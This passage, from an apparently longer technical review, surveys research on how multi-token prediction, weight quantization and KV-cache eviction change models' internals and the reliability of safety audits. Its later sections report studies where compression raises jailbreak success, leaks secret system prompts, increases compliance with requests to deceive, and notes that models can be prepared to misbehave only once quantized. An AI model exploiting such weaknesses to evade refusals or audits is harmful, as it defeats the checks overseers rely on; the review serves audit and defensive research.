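Suppose "of course" and "no problem" are equally likely replies. A parallel head for the second word can only split its probability between "course" and "problem". DeepSeek's sequential module receives "of" as input and can give "course" a high probability, so the main model's vector needs to hold less information. The two designs may therefore shape hidden states differently. Most research on MTP's effects inside a model uses parallel heads, while DeepSeek and MiniMax use sequential modules.

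The forms are hard to compare fairly. *LightMTP* (2026) compares objectives that all cover the same four positions and have the same loss weight. This meant giving DeepSeek's version three modules and a weight of 1, whereas DeepSeek used one module and a weight of 0.3, later reduced to 0.1.

### Tracing a path backwards

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to find paths in star graphs, where several separate paths leave one start node. The prompt lists the edges and names the start and end nodes, and the model must write out the path between them. Only the first step is hard, because the model must work out which branch leads to the end node. After that, every node has a single outgoing edge.

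In ordinary training the model always sees the correct earlier nodes, so it can predict most of the path by following edges, without learning which branch to choose. Bachmann and Nagarajan described this failure in 2024 and called it the Clever Hans cheat. With two paths of five nodes, the next-token models of Huang and colleagues stayed at chance, 50%, however much data they had. Models trained to predict one more token reached 100% with half a million examples. During generation, all the models used only the first head and produced one token at a time.

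In a binary tree, the path branches at every node, which removes the shortcut of simply following edges. Next-token models improved on this task with more data and more parameters, but MTP models still did better in most settings, especially when data or parameters were limited.

Huang and colleagues also tried two harder puzzles. In Countdown, the model uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it assigns true or false to seven variables so that 45 logical clauses all hold.

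| Tokens predicted at each position | Countdown accuracy | 3-SAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The gain on 3-SAT is very large, while the gain on Countdown is under five points. The Countdown figures come from the point in training where each model scored highest.

To explain the advantage, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a graph with two paths of three nodes. One of their inputs is 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3. The first eight numbers are the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, and the last two are the end node 0 and the start node 3. The correct next token is 6. The network can find it in two steps:

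1. In layer 1, each position copies the token just before it. The last position picks up the end node 0, and the 0 in the edge 6→0 picks up 6.
2. In layer 2, the last position searches the edge list for 0, finds the edge 6→0, and reads the 6 stored there.

The network thus works backwards from the goal. It never uses the start node, because the answer is always the node before the goal in a graph this small.

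Weights that implement this solution exist under either objective, but training has to reach them. In the simplified model, the head that predicts two tokens ahead reads layer 1 directly. Its target is the end node, which the prompt always places one position back. The loss from this head therefore trains layer 1 to copy the previous token regardless of layer 2's state, and layer 2 can then learn the search. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling.

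With the next-token loss alone, layer 1 learns only through layer 2, which at first averages over all ten positions. The answer is somewhere in the edge list but never in the position just before the last. On average, the push on the weight for looking one token back is proportional to

1/648 − 1/100

which is negative. For looking further back it is proportional to 1/648 + 1/400, which is positive. Training therefore starts by moving away from the solution.

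The proof assumes that the two layers are trained in separate phases, that each head reads from a fixed layer, and that the end node comes right before the start node. For the next-token loss, it shows only the direction of the first training steps. The solution also works only for the hard token. After writing 6, the same weights would produce 6 again instead of 0, and the gradient that should correct this is vanishingly small.

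Huang and colleagues then trained a standard transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters on graphs with five paths. The model trained with the next-token loss scored 97% on the training examples and 20% on new ones, the rate expected from guessing among five branches. The model trained to predict three tokens scored 100% on both. At the hard step, the three-token model attended mainly to the end node, in layers 3 and 4, while the next-token model attended mainly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8. This fits the backward search, though activation patching would be a stronger test.

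The authors conclude that multi-token objectives favour "robust and interpretable reasoning circuits". A short algorithm that researchers can look for would make a model easier to inspect. But the authors compared a model that solved the task with one that memorised its training data. To test whether multi-token prediction makes circuits more interpretable, researchers would have to compare two models that both solve the task, for instance on binary trees with plenty of data.

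### Correct links and spurious ones

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, studied graphs that a model must memorise during training. The test is whether it can join pieces of paths that it has only seen separately. In their simplified one-layer model, the score of node k as the next step is

M[current node, k] + V[target node, k]

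Matrix M should learn which nodes are neighbours, and matrix V should learn which nodes lead to the target. To predict two steps ahead, the model multiplies the scores from M and V by a third matrix, the transfer layer.

Both the proof and the experiments show that the transfer layer learns the edges of the graph. In a trained model, the layer's average entry was 0.82 for real edges and −0.01 for other pairs. Through this layer, the two-step loss can also help V learn connections missing from the data, because if A leads to B in one step and B leads to the target, then A leads to the target too. When the researchers fixed the transfer layer to the true edges, V's average weight was 0.63 for connections in the data, 0.34 for correct ones missing from it, and −0.01 for the rest.

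The same process also put false edges into M, with an average weight of 0.16 compared with 1.90 for real ones. A researcher reading such a matrix would see the graph's structure quite clearly, but would have to check whether a weak entry is a real edge or a by-product of predicting two steps ahead. Huang and colleagues object that this analysis is largely qualitative and doesn't formally compare the two objectives.

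The benefit of MTP depended on its form and on the model's capacity. On Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, next-token training reached 77.9% with the most data, Meta's parallel heads 76.3% and DeepSeek's sequential form 80.2%. On the harder paths in graphs of 300 nodes, adding a second predicted token lowered accuracy from 56% to 50% when the model's vectors had 120 dimensions, but raised it slightly when they had 320. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the training signals conflict when there are more nodes than dimensions. Superposition arises under the same condition, so MTP might make the hidden states of such a model more tangled, but this would need to be measured separately.

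### How far ahead the hidden states look

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured lookahead directly. They trained matched models the size of GPT-3 Small, with and without parallel heads, and compressed the hidden states into a small set of discrete codes. They then computed the mutual information between two codes,

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

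which is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other. Here A summarises what the model computed while reading the prompt, and B summarises its final-layer state at a later token. A high value means that the prompt states already contain information about that later token.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, and the decline was slightly slower with MTP. In a path-finding task with two intermediate nodes, the prompt states held more information about the second node than the first under both objectives. So next-token training can also produce lookahead, and perhaps some backward search, if the task requires it.

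To test whether models retain information about alternative paths, the researchers used graphs with two correct paths and one decoy. For problems that a model solved, they measured how much information the prompt states contained about the correct path the model didn't use, then divided that by how much they contained about the decoy.

| Path length | Objective | Unused path relative to decoy | Accuracy |
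|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

In each pair, the more accurate model has the higher ratio, regardless of its training objective. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues find no consistent differences between the objectives. This finding is compatible with the star-graph results if multi-token prediction matters most on tasks where next-token training fails outright.

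The logit lens shows only the information in a hidden state that bears on the next token, so it can miss what the state encodes about later tokens. In the two-layer model of Huang and colleagues, the next-token head takes only the output of layer 2 as input. A lens built from that head would miss the end node that layer 1 has already retrieved.

MTP also offers a partial remedy, because auditors can use the extra heads as ready-made lenses for later tokens if the developer publishes them. With DeepSeek's module, they could also supply a different next token and see what the module predicts after it. But the module has its own transformer block, so, like a flexible probe, it may compute information that the main model's state does not contain.

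All this evidence about internal mechanisms comes from models with at most a few hundred million parameters, mostly on graphs, grammars and puzzles. The experiments test accuracy on new problems, not resistance to jailbreaks or other adversarial inputs. There is little, if any, evidence on whether MTP affects that resistance.

### Drafting without changing the output

The effect of MTP on generation speed is much easier to establish. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the main model accepts 80% to 90% of the tokens that the MTP module drafts, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. According to *GLM-5* (2026), DeepSeek trained the module to predict one extra token but uses it to draft two, so the second token is accepted less often. GLM-5's developers instead trained three MTP layers with shared parameters, and the model's average accepted length was 2.76 tokens, compared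 with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Exact verification preserves the main model's output distribution only if the system selects which drafts to check without using the tokens in them. Suppose the main model and the drafter both give "yes" and "no" a probability of 50%. If the system checks the draft only when it is "yes", and otherwise discards it and samples a new token from the main model, it outputs "yes" 75% of the time.

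*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek avoids this bias. A drafter proposes up to five tokens, and a scheduler decides how many to check given the server load. In production, the scheduler sets the total number of checks from confidence estimates made two steps earlier, before the current drafts exist. If implemented correctly, drafting should not alter an evaluation apart from small numerical effects, and an auditor can test the main model without the drafter.

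DeepSeek has since separated the drafter from the main model's training. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* keep DeepSeek-V3's MTP objective unchanged, although DSpark replaced the MTP module as their drafter two weeks after the preview release. DeepSeek trained the next model without this objective and kept it frozen while first training DSpark. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that the two are trained together later, but no gradients from the drafter's loss reach the main model, so the drafter cannot shape the representations that an auditor would study.

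MiniMax's engineers also trained their MTP modules with the main model frozen throughout, and the modules ended up worse than with joint training, possibly because joint training lets the main model adapt its hidden states to make later tokens easier to predict. If so, findings about lookahead in DeepSeek-V4 may not hold for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Comparing the two released models would not settle the question, because they also differ in size and attention design.

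## Before-and-after comparisons: lowering numerical precision

Low precision is easier to study than a training objective because anyone with a finished model's weights can round them to fewer bits and compare the model before and after, without training anything. Most of the evidence on precision comes from such comparisons. But leading developers increasingly train models in low precision from the start, and findings about rounded models may not apply to models trained that way.

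### Two routes to a 4-bit model

When someone rounds a finished model, its training took no account of the rounding. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the alternative, quantization-aware training. DeepSeek used it for the routed experts' weights during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It works as follows:

1. The training system keeps a 32-bit master copy of every expert weight.
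2. It rounds this copy to the 4-bit MXFP4 format, then converts the result to 8 bits for computing. The second conversion loses nothing, because the 8-bit format can represent the rounded values exactly.
3. It computes the loss and the gradients with the rounded weights.
4. It applies the gradients to the master copy as if no rounding had taken place.

If a master weight is 1.3 and its block has a scale of 0.5, the model computes with 1.5. If a few updates lower the master weight to 1.2, the model computes with 1.0. Because the loss is computed with these rounded weights, it includes the damage from rounding, and other weights can adjust to reduce that damage. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers, DeepSeek generates those answers with the real 4-bit weights so that the model behaves as it will in deployment.

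Auditors can study the same 4-bit experts that DeepSeek trained the model to use, and can convert them to 16 bits for analysis without changing their values. But outsiders can't make a before-and-after comparison without the master copy. NVIDIA compared 4-bit and 8-bit training, but it measured accuracy rather than internal features or refusals. The studies below all rounded models after training.

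### Counting neurons

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) examined six models with up to 7 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The share of "dead" neurons, whose activation stays at or near zero on every input, barely changed in any of the six models. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, for example, it was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, improved in some cases and worsened in others.

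They also expected rounding to make neurons more redundant, because different weights can round to the same value. But Phi-2 had fewer pairs of strongly correlated neurons after rounding than at 16 bits, and Llama-2-7B barely changed. At 4 bits, the number of neurons that contribute most to an answer rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. This count includes only neurons with more than 80% of the strongest neuron's contribution, so a change in that one neuron can shift the count considerably.

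Singh and Sajjad report no drastic change that would discourage quantization. Stable totals are only mildly reassuring to an auditor, though, because a layer can have the same number of dead neurons before and after quantization while its live neurons respond to somewhat different things.

### Using high-precision tools on a rounded model

An auditor with an SAE for the 16-bit model would like to reuse it on the 4-bit version. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether this works on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan kept the SAE fixed, ran the original and the rounded model on the same tokens, and correlated each feature's activations across the two. A feature counted as "survived" if its correlation was above 0.9 and "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

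| Bits per weight | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: features damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity | Pythia: features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% |

The old SAE still works at 8 bits. The results in the 4-bit row are probably worse than those of a typical 4-bit model, because Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, with a single scale for all the weights that feed one output instead of a separate scale for each small block of weights.

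Duan stresses that perplexity can miss the damage, since at 7 bits Gemma's perplexity improved while 19% of its features fell below the survival threshold. That improvement is hard to interpret because the unrounded model's perplexity was 459 on short blocks and 46 on longer ones, which suggests that the test didn't show the model at its best. Correlation also ignores scale. If rounding halved a feature's strength everywhere, the feature would count as surviving, but an alarm set to go off at a fixed strength could stop working.

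A feature's peak activation helps predict whether it will survive rounding. At 6 bits, 92% of the Gemma features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. An auditor could therefore estimate which features to rely on before examining the rounded model.

Training a new SAE on the rounded model and matching its features to the old ones would be a poor substitute for Duan's test. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) reports the results of rounding stored GPT-2 activations, though not the model itself, and retraining an SAE on them. Rounding from 32 to 16 bits preserved 60.6% of the original features, but even changing one value in a million by the smallest possible step preserved only 70.5%. Most of the apparent loss therefore comes from unstable SAE training.

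Lowering precision seems to affect steering vectors less. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream during generation to change the model's behaviour, usually the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed such vectors separately at each precision in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 8-bit vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.989 with the 16-bit ones. At 4 bits, the similarity ranged from 0.945 to 0.990, equivalent to angles of 8 to 19 degrees. Similar directions didn't guarantee similar abilities, since Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems without any steering fell from 54.5% to 36.5% at 4 bits.

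Bhandari and Wade didn't test a 16-bit vector on a rounded model, but Makarov (2026) did in *One Vector or Many?*, using two models with 2 billion parameters. That study used a more elaborate form of steering, which pushes different tokens in different directions to reduce toxic output. When steering fitted at full precision was applied to the 4-bit model, the output was not significantly more toxic than with steering refitted on the 4-bit model. The result is still consistent with a small increase in toxicity, equal to at most 14% of the toxicity that an ordinary steering vector leaves.

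Maps of attention heads transfer less well. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) maps the heads that put their weight on the first token of a text. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, lowering the precision to 4 bits reduced the overlap between two such maps by 0.10, while using a different kind of text reduced it by 0.21. An auditor who reuses a head map therefore has at least as much reason to worry about a change of text as about a change in precision.

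It is hard to find tests that train a linear probe at full precision and then apply it to a quantized model. Indirect evidence suggests that quantization shifts the activations in a consistent way. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) briefly fine-tuned models to report whether they were running at 16, 8 or 4 bits. Accuracy on new wordings of the question reached almost 100% within 600 training steps, but stayed at chance in a control with three identical 16-bit models.

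Whether a shift in activations harms a linear probe depends on the shift's direction. The probe computes a score w · h from the activation h, so a shift δ changes the score by w · δ. A shift perpendicular to w, however large, leaves the score unchanged. An auditor can check for harm by running the old probe on just a few hundred labelled examples at the new precision.

### Damage and repair in larger models

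Rounding can also damage one component while the rest of the network makes up for it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this compensation on a simple task. If a text says that Mary and John went to a shop and John gave a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Certain attention heads retrieve the right name, and later "copy-suppression" heads partly cancel what they retrieved. For a given intervention on the retrieval heads, the accounting is

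H = D − R − B − N

where D is the direct contribution those heads lost and H is the loss that reaches the output. R is the relief from weaker suppression, B is the change in all other heads and feed-forward networks, and N is a correction for the final rescaling.

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing enough retrieval heads to cause a loss, D, of 0.5 logits in each. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than was lost. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits were still missing at the output. One reason is that the small model already suppresses the answer by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so it can recover more by reducing that suppression.

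They report the same trend after rounding the heads' weights to 4 bits instead of removing them. In the smallest model, rounding ten heads reduced their contribution by 1.70 logits but lowered the output by only 0.54 logits, so a benchmark would have measured less than a third of the internal damage.

These results suggest that a small model's tolerance of 4-bit rounding is weak evidence that a larger model in the same family will tolerate it, even if both were trained on the same data. They don't show that rounding generally harms large models more than small ones, because the main comparison covers a single task and holds the initial damage equal. Rounding a whole large model might damage its retrieval heads less than rounding a small one would.

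### Explanations that models give for their own answers

Many users ask a model why it gave an answer rather than inspect its activations. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of self-explanation in six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, quantized to 4 or 8 bits with three methods. One kind is a written justification, and the other is a counterfactual, in which the model minimally edits the input so that its answer should change.

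An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Counterfactuals can be checked directly by giving the model its edited text and seeing whether the answer changes as intended. One test of written justifications is to plant a bias in the prompt and check whether the explanation reveals its influence. Another is to compare how much each part of the input influences the answer with how much it influences the explanation.

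Quantization lowered faithfulness by at most 3.9% on average and automatically measured quality by at most 4.4%, though individual results moved in both directions. When Qwen2.5-7B edited news articles to change their predicted topic, it succeeded 35.4% of the time at full precision, 31.2% with one 8-bit method and 42.0% with another. Quantization matters little compared with the failure of about two thirds of these edits at full precision.

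In a study with 48 participants, ratings of the explanations' trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5% after quantization. A language model's ratings of the explanations didn't show this pattern and correlated weakly or negatively with the human ratings. Developers who rely on automatic judges could therefore miss a decline that their users notice. However, the participants judged how convincing the explanations were, and a convincing explanation can be unfaithful.

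### Refusals and deception

The evidence on safety behaviour is less settled. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) argues that quantization weakens some capabilities and safeguards much more than others. It compares Qwen3-4B at 16 bits with an 8-bit version, a plain 4-bit version (INT4) and one made with AWQ, which protects the weights that matter most for typical activations. Another language model judged the answers.

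| What the test counts | 16 bits | 8 bits | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complies with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Handles ordinary user requests | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

At INT4 precision, the model still followed explicit instructions but complied more often with requests to deceive. Multiple-choice tests did not show a similar divergence between general abilities and alignment.

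Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model family, used 300 samples per test without repeating the runs, and computed no confidence intervals. A rough calculation that treats the two versions' answers as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 8 points for the 11-point rise in deception and about 6 points for the 4-point rise in unsafe compliance. The rise in unsafe compliance could therefore easily be noise. The rise in deception is the largest of twelve changes in the table, and the largest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

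The smaller Qwen3-1.7B appears to do much worse, with compliance on unsafe requests rising from 57% to 78% at INT4. But the share of replies that a test for repeated phrases flagged as incoherent also rose, from 3% to 42%. Some of the apparent loss of safety may be incoherent replies that the judge misclassified as compliant.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, provides stronger evidence, because Kaya registered the main tests in advance, compared both versions on the same prompts, and used an 8-bit version as a baseline. The study covers three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found two clear changes at 4 bits, in opposite directions:

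- Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push into harmful answers. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the model continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Human labels put the increase at 19 points, with an interval from 6 to 33.
- Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. It complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

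Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting. At 8 bits, none of the three models showed a significant change, although many individual answers changed, as can also happen between two runs of the same model.

Several results suggest that moderate quantization usually preserves safety behaviour. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format that llama.cpp uses to run models on personal computers, shifted neither of Kaya's two affected models. In an earlier audit that Kaya cites, no Q4_K_M version changed refusal rates by more than 3 points, while some other low-bit versions changed them by up to 57. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that quantized models, unlike pruned models (which have had weights deleted), kept both their safety and the original "refusal direction", a direction in the residual stream that largely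 controls whether a model refuses.

Even a stable internal signal is not enough to show that a particular version is safe. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding moved activations along the refusal direction in both affected models, but also in versions whose behaviour hadn't changed. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) describes ten cases in which a quantized model kept acceptable quality scores while its refusals got substantially worse. Four standard probes of the models' internal states failed to identify the dangerous versions.

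### Why the same number of bits gives different results

Kaya's results show that neither the number of bits nor the loss in text prediction determines the effect on refusals. MXFP4 harmed text prediction most in all three models, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's response to the supplied openings unchanged and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks by 16 points.

A simple approximation helps to explain this. If eᵢ is the rounding error in weight i, and sᵢ is how strongly a behaviour responds to that weight, the behaviour changes by about

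Σ sᵢ eᵢ

The change in behaviour depends on which weight gets which error. If two weights have sensitivities of 2 and −1, errors of 0.1 and −0.1 respectively change the behaviour by 0.3. Swapping the errors makes the change −0.3.

Kaya tested this idea on the two affected models. Randomly shuffled rounding errors and random noise of the same size changed behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the changes averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error reversed the estimated effect. With the real errors halved, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell by 5.8 points, roughly half the 10.3-point fall with the full errors.

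Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found larger swings in a preference that a model had picked up indirectly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been told to love pandas. The sequences never mention pandas, yet the trained model named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, versus 17% for control models. One 4-bit method, HQQ, raised this to 61–67%, while another, NF4, lowered it to 28–30%, even though the two methods' rounding errors were almost the same size.

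This difference did not show up in the model's weights, where both methods preserved more than 99% of the change from training, measured along its original direction. Under HQQ, the matching direction in the activations also stayed largely intact. Masud and Shefa don't report the activation measurement for NF4, where the preference nearly disappeared, so a probe might have detected the loss.

A preference trained on text that openly praised pandas was much more stable. Its strength stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times the original when the two 4-bit methods rounded the same layers. But the indirect training took 342 steps, compared with 9 for the open training, and changed the weights more. Masud and Shefa therefore can't tell whether the indirectly trained preference was less stable because it was hidden or because its training changed the weights more. They also studied only one model and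 one harmless trait.

Developers could try to make safety training less sensitive to such errors. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short extra stage after ordinary safety training. This stage measures the loss at randomly disturbed weights and adjusts the model so that small disturbances do less harm, concentrating on the layers where noise or quantization weakens safety most. Kaya's results suggest this may leave a gap, since a model can withstand random noise on average and still react to one particular pattern of rounding errors.

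### What an audit of one version covers

An audit of a 16-bit model is informative about its 8-bit version but much less so about its 4-bit version. Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. An audit's conclusions therefore apply to the exact version the auditor examined, and extending them to another version requires a new comparison.

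To identify that version, an auditor has to record more than the model's name and the number of bits, because HQQ and NF4 gave opposite results at 4 bits even with the same layers rounded and the same block size. Even the weight file may not be enough, because in the software Singh and Sajjad used, a loading option determines whether the same file becomes a 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit model.

An audit of DeepSeek-V4's released 4-bit experts covers the weights that DeepSeek intended people to use, but not a copy that a third party has compressed further. A service operator can also leave the weights unchanged and round the KV cache, which changes the stored values the model uses for earlier text.

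## Before-and-after comparisons: shrinking the KV cache of a finished model

Serving software can shrink the KV cache of a finished model by rounding entries, merging several into an average, or dropping some (eviction). None of these methods changes the weights, so before-and-after comparisons are as easy as with rounded weights. Most of these comparisons concern eviction.

### How eviction methods choose

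The software has to drop entries before it knows which ones later tokens will need, so every method relies on a rule of thumb. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, compared five of them:

- **StreamingLLM** keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, whatever their content.
- **H2O** keeps the entries that have received the most attention from later tokens.
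- **SnapKV** keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt.
- **TOVA** uses only the attention from the very last token.
- **K-Norm** ignores attention and drops the longest key vectors, because short ones tend to attract more attention.

According to *vToken* (2026), H2O's developers reported halving the cache with little increase in perplexity. More aggressive eviction can ruin a model's answers. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) tested caches that held 7% to 27% of the longest prompts. Methods that did not explicitly protect the start and end of the prompt never exceeded 12% of the full-cache answer quality. They probably failed because they dropped the markers that separate the instructions, the text and the question.

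Eviction can also remove much more of one instruction than of another. Suppose a 100-token system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, contains a 40-token instruction to keep the prompt secret and a 60-token instruction on how to answer. The operator halves the cache with StreamingLLM, which keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 46. The last row of the table shows a variant that also keeps the first 4 tokens but divides the other 46 places between the instructions in proportion to their length.

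| Order and method | Secrecy instruction kept | Answering instruction kept |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy first, StreamingLLM | 4 of 40 (10%) | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Secrecy last, StreamingLLM | 40 of 40 (100%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Secrecy first, equal shares | 21 of 40 (53%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |

SnapKV can produce a similar imbalance, because the last few tokens belong to the second instruction and attend mostly to it. Even after a token's entry is dropped, though, later entries may carry some of the token's content, because the model computed them while it could still attend to that token.

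### Forgotten instructions and leaked prompts

Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as which language to answer in. They varied the compression ratio, the share of cache entries removed, from 0 to 0.9. Some kinds of instruction failed at much lower ratios than others. With StreamingLLM, the models almost always followed language instructions at low ratios, but quickly stopped doing so as the ratio rose. The differences between kinds of instruction appeared at lower ratios when a prompt contained several instructions, which suggests that competition for places in the cache matters too, not just how hard each instruction is to preserve.

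They then put a secrecy instruction in front of the IFEval instructions, compressed only this system prompt, and asked the models to repeat all previous instructions, without using a jailbreak or other trick. They measured leakage as the share of the hidden instructions that reappeared in the reply in the same order. Leakage was minimal at low compression ratios and rose sharply at higher ones, while the models continued to follow the IFEval instructions well. At very high ratios it fell again, because too little of the prompt remained for the models to reproduce.

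When the secrecy instruction came last, the models quickly got worse at following the other instructions instead. The share of each instruction's entries that a method kept largely explains this pattern, and StreamingLLM and SnapKV had the strongest bias. But K-Norm dropped entries from both instructions at nearly equal rates and still performed poorly, so which tokens a method keeps also matters.

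Two simple changes helped. One gives each instruction an equal share, as in the example. The other is a whitelist, which stops the software from dropping the key phrase of the secrecy instruction. Chen and colleagues scored each change as half the gain in instruction-following plus half the reduction in leakage, averaged over ratios from 0.4 to 0.7:

| Method | Equal shares, Llama | Equal shares, Qwen | Whitelist, Llama | Whitelist, Qwen |
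|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.169 |
| SnapKV | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.124 |
| TOVA | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| H2O | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.114 |
| K-Norm | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

If instruction-following stays the same, a score of 0.22 means that leakage fell by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a large effect, but equal shares helped this much only with StreamingLLM, the crudest of the attention-blind methods. For TOVA, the gains from equal shares were smaller than their variation. Compression also does not cause every leak, since in a separate test the models leaked system prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words even without it.

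### Refusals under eviction

Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, studied how eviction affects refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. Their baseline, FastKV, processes all tokens in the lower layers and passes only the quarter with the highest attention scores to the upper layers. They attacked the model with AdvPrompter, which trains a second language model to write jailbreak prompts. When that second model was Mistral-NeMo, FastKV raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 63%, averaged over ten random seeds. When it was Llama itself, the rate rose from 44% to 51%.

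AnchorKV changes which tokens FastKV keeps. Ni and Lao first computed the average key vector of harmful prompts at layer 15 and subtracted the average for harmless prompts with similar wording. This gives a "harm direction" for the keys. Each token then gets the score

a − λ ā h

where a is its attention score in FastKV, ā is the average attention score, h is how far its key lies beyond a threshold along the harm direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a = 1.5, ā = 1, h = 0.3 and λ = 10, the score falls from 1.5 to −1.5, and the software will probably drop the token. The first four tokens and the 30% with the highest attention scores are exempt.

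| Setting | Attack success | Average on LongBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 30% (ten-seed average) | 49.2 |
| FastKV | 68% | 47.6 |
| AnchorKV, λ = 1 | 15% | 47.5 |
| AnchorKV, λ = 10 | 13% | 46.6 |
| AnchorKV, λ = 100 | 55% | 44.8 |
| AnchorKV, λ = 300 | 78% | 43.7 |

LongBench is a set of 16 tasks on long texts. At λ = 10, AnchorKV lowered the score there by about one point, less than FastKV itself had. When the penalty was too strong, attacks succeeded more often than with FastKV alone. All the attack results except the full-cache figure come from a single random seed.

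AnchorKV seems to do more than preserve the original refusals, since 13% is well below the full-cache rate. It is unclear why, because Ni and Lao suggest that eviction weakens refusals by dropping the harmful words that would trigger them, yet AnchorKV makes dropping those words more likely. They also describe models falling back on stock safety phrases when too little of the prompt remains. Their test counts any reply containing such a phrase as a refusal, so this could explain part of the improvement. They did not directly test how often AnchorKV refuses harmless requests, which would help settle this.

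Searching replies for stock refusal phrases can also exaggerate the damage from eviction. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of filler, and kept only the first four cache entries and the last 30%. A keyword search measured a refusal rate of 98.0% with the full cache and 80.5% after eviction, while a trained classifier measured 99.0% and 99.5%. The two methods disagreed on 56 replies, and a human annotator agreed with the classifier on 53 of them. The model was still declining to help, but in different words. In Llama-3.2-3B, the keyword rate fell from 96% to 39% while the classifier's stayed at 100%.

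The rise in attack success under FastKV may therefore be partly a change in wording. But in this experiment the harmful request came at the end of the prompt and stayed in the cache, whereas FastKV can drop parts of the request. The classifier also measured some real damage on a different set of harmful requests, a fall from 97.0% to 92.5%.

### Refusals under rounding

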